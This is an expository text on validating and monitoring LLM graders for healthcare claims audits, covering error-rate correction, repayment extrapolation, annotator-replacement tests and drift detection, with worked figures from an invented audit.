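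Suppose an auditor measures a model's sensitivity as 0.80 and its specificity as 0.95 at one hospital, then applies the same values to a second. The model flags 11% of claims at the first hospital and 12% at the second, so the corrected rates are 8.0% and 9.3%. If specificity at the second hospital is actually 0.93, its true rate is 6.8%, and the auditor has ranked the two hospitals in the wrong order.

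*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in a comparison of two AI models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models confidently put the worse model ahead.

Fiedler recommends calculating J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each group. A J of zero means the grader doesn't distinguish good from bad, and the effect of any mismatch in borrowed error rates is proportional to 1/J. Auditors should also check whether J differs between the groups. Finding no difference isn't enough to justify sharing the rates, because the check may be too small to detect one. In the hospital example, J differs by only 0.02.

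### From a sample to a repayment demand

Suppose each of the 10,000 claims paid $200, and the provider must repay the full amount for every bad claim. Using the raw flags would produce a demand of $240,000, and using the corrected rate would reduce it to about $187,000. If the grader's specificity were actually 0.93, the corrected demand would be about $137,000. Overestimating the specificity by two percentage points would therefore cost the provider about $50,000.

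Collecting on every flagged claim would take about $91,000 on sound claims and leave about $37,000 uncollected on bad claims the model missed. An extrapolated demand can avoid overcharging in total, but it doesn't identify the bad claims or the clinics responsible for them. If the claims came from 50 clinics, 300 reviews would provide only six per clinic.

Even the best design in the table leaves a range of about $144,000 to $229,000. An insurer that demanded the lower figure would be much less likely to overcharge and would have a reason to pay for more reviews.

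Extrapolation also makes each human finding expensive for the provider. In the sample of 94 flagged and 206 unflagged claims, each bad flagged claim adds about $2,600 to the demand and each bad unflagged claim adds about $8,500, so the provider has good reason to contest every finding.

Claims differ in price, so auditors should estimate dollars overpaid instead of multiplying an error rate by total payments. The two-stage formula works for this if human reviewers record the overpayment on each claim, counting underpayments as negative. Expensive claims need separate treatment because a single $5,000 overpayment among the 206 unflagged claims would add about $214,000 to the estimate, more than the whole original demand. The simplest solution is to review every very expensive claim, as KePRO did in the equipment audit.

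### Whether a model can replace one member of a panel

The methods above use the model without testing whether it is as good as a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model represents a group of reviewers as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three people to review the same set of records, which usually contains 50 to 100 records.

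The test leaves out one reviewer at a time. For each record, it compares how well the model and the omitted reviewer agree with the remaining reviewers. It then calculates the share of records on which each does at least as well as the other. The model beats the omitted reviewer if its share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus an allowance, ε. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers, which means at least two when there are three.

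The allowance reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the model agrees better with the other experts on eight of 100 charts, the left-out expert does on 15, and they tie on 77. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 85% and the expert's is 92%. Subtracting the 0.2 allowance lowers the expert's share to 72%, so the model wins comfortably even though the expert did better almost twice as often.

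This allowance seems too generous for payment audits. Experts' high fees are a reason to use them less, but the provider bears much of the cost of a wrong finding. Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice should account for the consequences of mistakes, and that high-stakes uses may need the model to beat more than half of the reviewers.

The test assumes that the panel's collective judgement is close to the truth, so it can't detect a mistake that the model shares with the panel. Weak reviewers also make the test easier to pass. The test is seriously unreliable when violations are rare. When experts rated the factual consistency of news summaries, 89% of the ratings were the top score, and a grader that always gave the top score would have passed. If violations were rare enough, an auditor who approved every chart without reading it would also pass.

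Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the records so that each type of finding counts equally. If five of 100 charts are non-compliant, each of those five counts 19 times as much as a compliant one. By their formula, the effective sample size is then only 19 charts, fewer than the 30 they consider the minimum for the standard test. A useful test of an audit therefore needs many more violations than a random 100 charts would contain.

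A newer version suits audit teams better because different people can review different records. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human findings for each record and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if this raises disagreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by significantly less than 10%. In simulations with 100 records, the test accepted 88% of models that were better than the human reviewers and fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

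With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on several other datasets, so a pass on one task is weak evidence of a pass on another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

Both tests look for a judgement that reviewers share, but sometimes more than one finding is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that the way researchers collect and combine ratings in such cases can change which grader looks best. For example, if either of two findings is reasonable on 20 of 100 claims and reviewers must choose one, a grader that gives only reasonable findings could still appear wrong on about ten of those 20.

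Auditors could let reviewers mark every finding the rule allows, and then report a range. A confidence interval calculated only from AdvanceMed's findings would not account for Palmetto's different findings on the same equipment claims.

### Three roles for a model

A model that only chooses records for human review can be fairly inaccurate and still useful. In the invented audit, 62% of flagged claims are violations, compared with 9.3% of randomly chosen ones, so an expert finds nearly seven times as many violations per claim read. False alarms mostly waste the expert's time, though they do more harm if the expert defers to the model. Missed violations matter most, because nobody reads those records. Human reviews of a random sample of unflagged records are essential for estimating how many violations the model misses, and they must continue after the model goes into use.

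When the model is used as a second reader, it grades the same records as a person, and an expert settles their disagreements. Shared errors matter most here because the expert doesn't see them. If the person has the same error rates as the model and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 1,160 of the 10,000 claims, both miss 37 bad claims, and both fail 23 sound ones. If the person instead misses half of the bad claims that the model misses, the number of bad claims missed by both rises from 37 to 93.

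The human reviewer should record a finding before seeing the model's. Experts also need to check a random sample of the findings on which the reviewer and model agree, since checking only disagreements misses errors that both made. This sample has to be large, because even if 300 agreed findings contain no mistakes, up to 1% of all agreed findings, or about 88 claims, could still be wrong.

When a model decides alone, the worst error is a missed violation if it is approving claims, since that costs the insurer money, and a false alarm if it is refusing claims or demanding repayment. For 95% of its flags to be correct in the invented audit, with sensitivity still at 0.80, the model would need a specificity of about 99.6%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the model on about 700 sound claims without a false alarm, and on more claims if any false alarms occurred.

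Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework for overseeing model graders in health care. They class documentation checks and data extraction for quality measures, both related to compliance auditing, as moderate risk and require a person to verify the output before any clinical use.

### Monitoring for drift

A grader that passed its tests still needs monitoring for drift, a later change in its accuracy. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies, and none tested whether a grader stayed reliable over time.

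MedJUDGE recommends locking the model version, recalibrating about every quarter and regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers. A deviation of more than 5% from the original performance triggers an alert. Fixed cases are good for detecting changes in the model but not changes in new charts, so auditors also need fresh random reviews.

The framework also suggests a formal review when people override the grader more than 15% of the time. It doesn't derive this threshold from data, and the threshold's meaning depends on which records people see. In the invented audit, careful experts who read only the flagged claims would override 38% of them, which would trigger a review even if the grader worked as expected. If they read every claim, they would override 6.4%. If the grader then broke down and passed everything, they would still override only 9.3%, so the failure would never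 trigger a review.

A better approach is to track flagged and unflagged records separately and look for changes from each group's usual rate. If experts check 100 random flagged claims a month and normally confirm 62%, results between about 48% and 77% are within three standard errors and could easily be due to chance. A result outside that range or a steady decline within it deserves investigation.

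Unreadable answers can also look like drift. If the software counts them as passes, a formatting fault will appear as better compliance, so Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers the software could read.

If drift makes the grader worse, the two-stage estimate remains valid but becomes less precise, as long as experts review a new random sample each quarter. A correction that still uses last year's sensitivity and specificity becomes biased, and its confidence interval does not reflect that bias.
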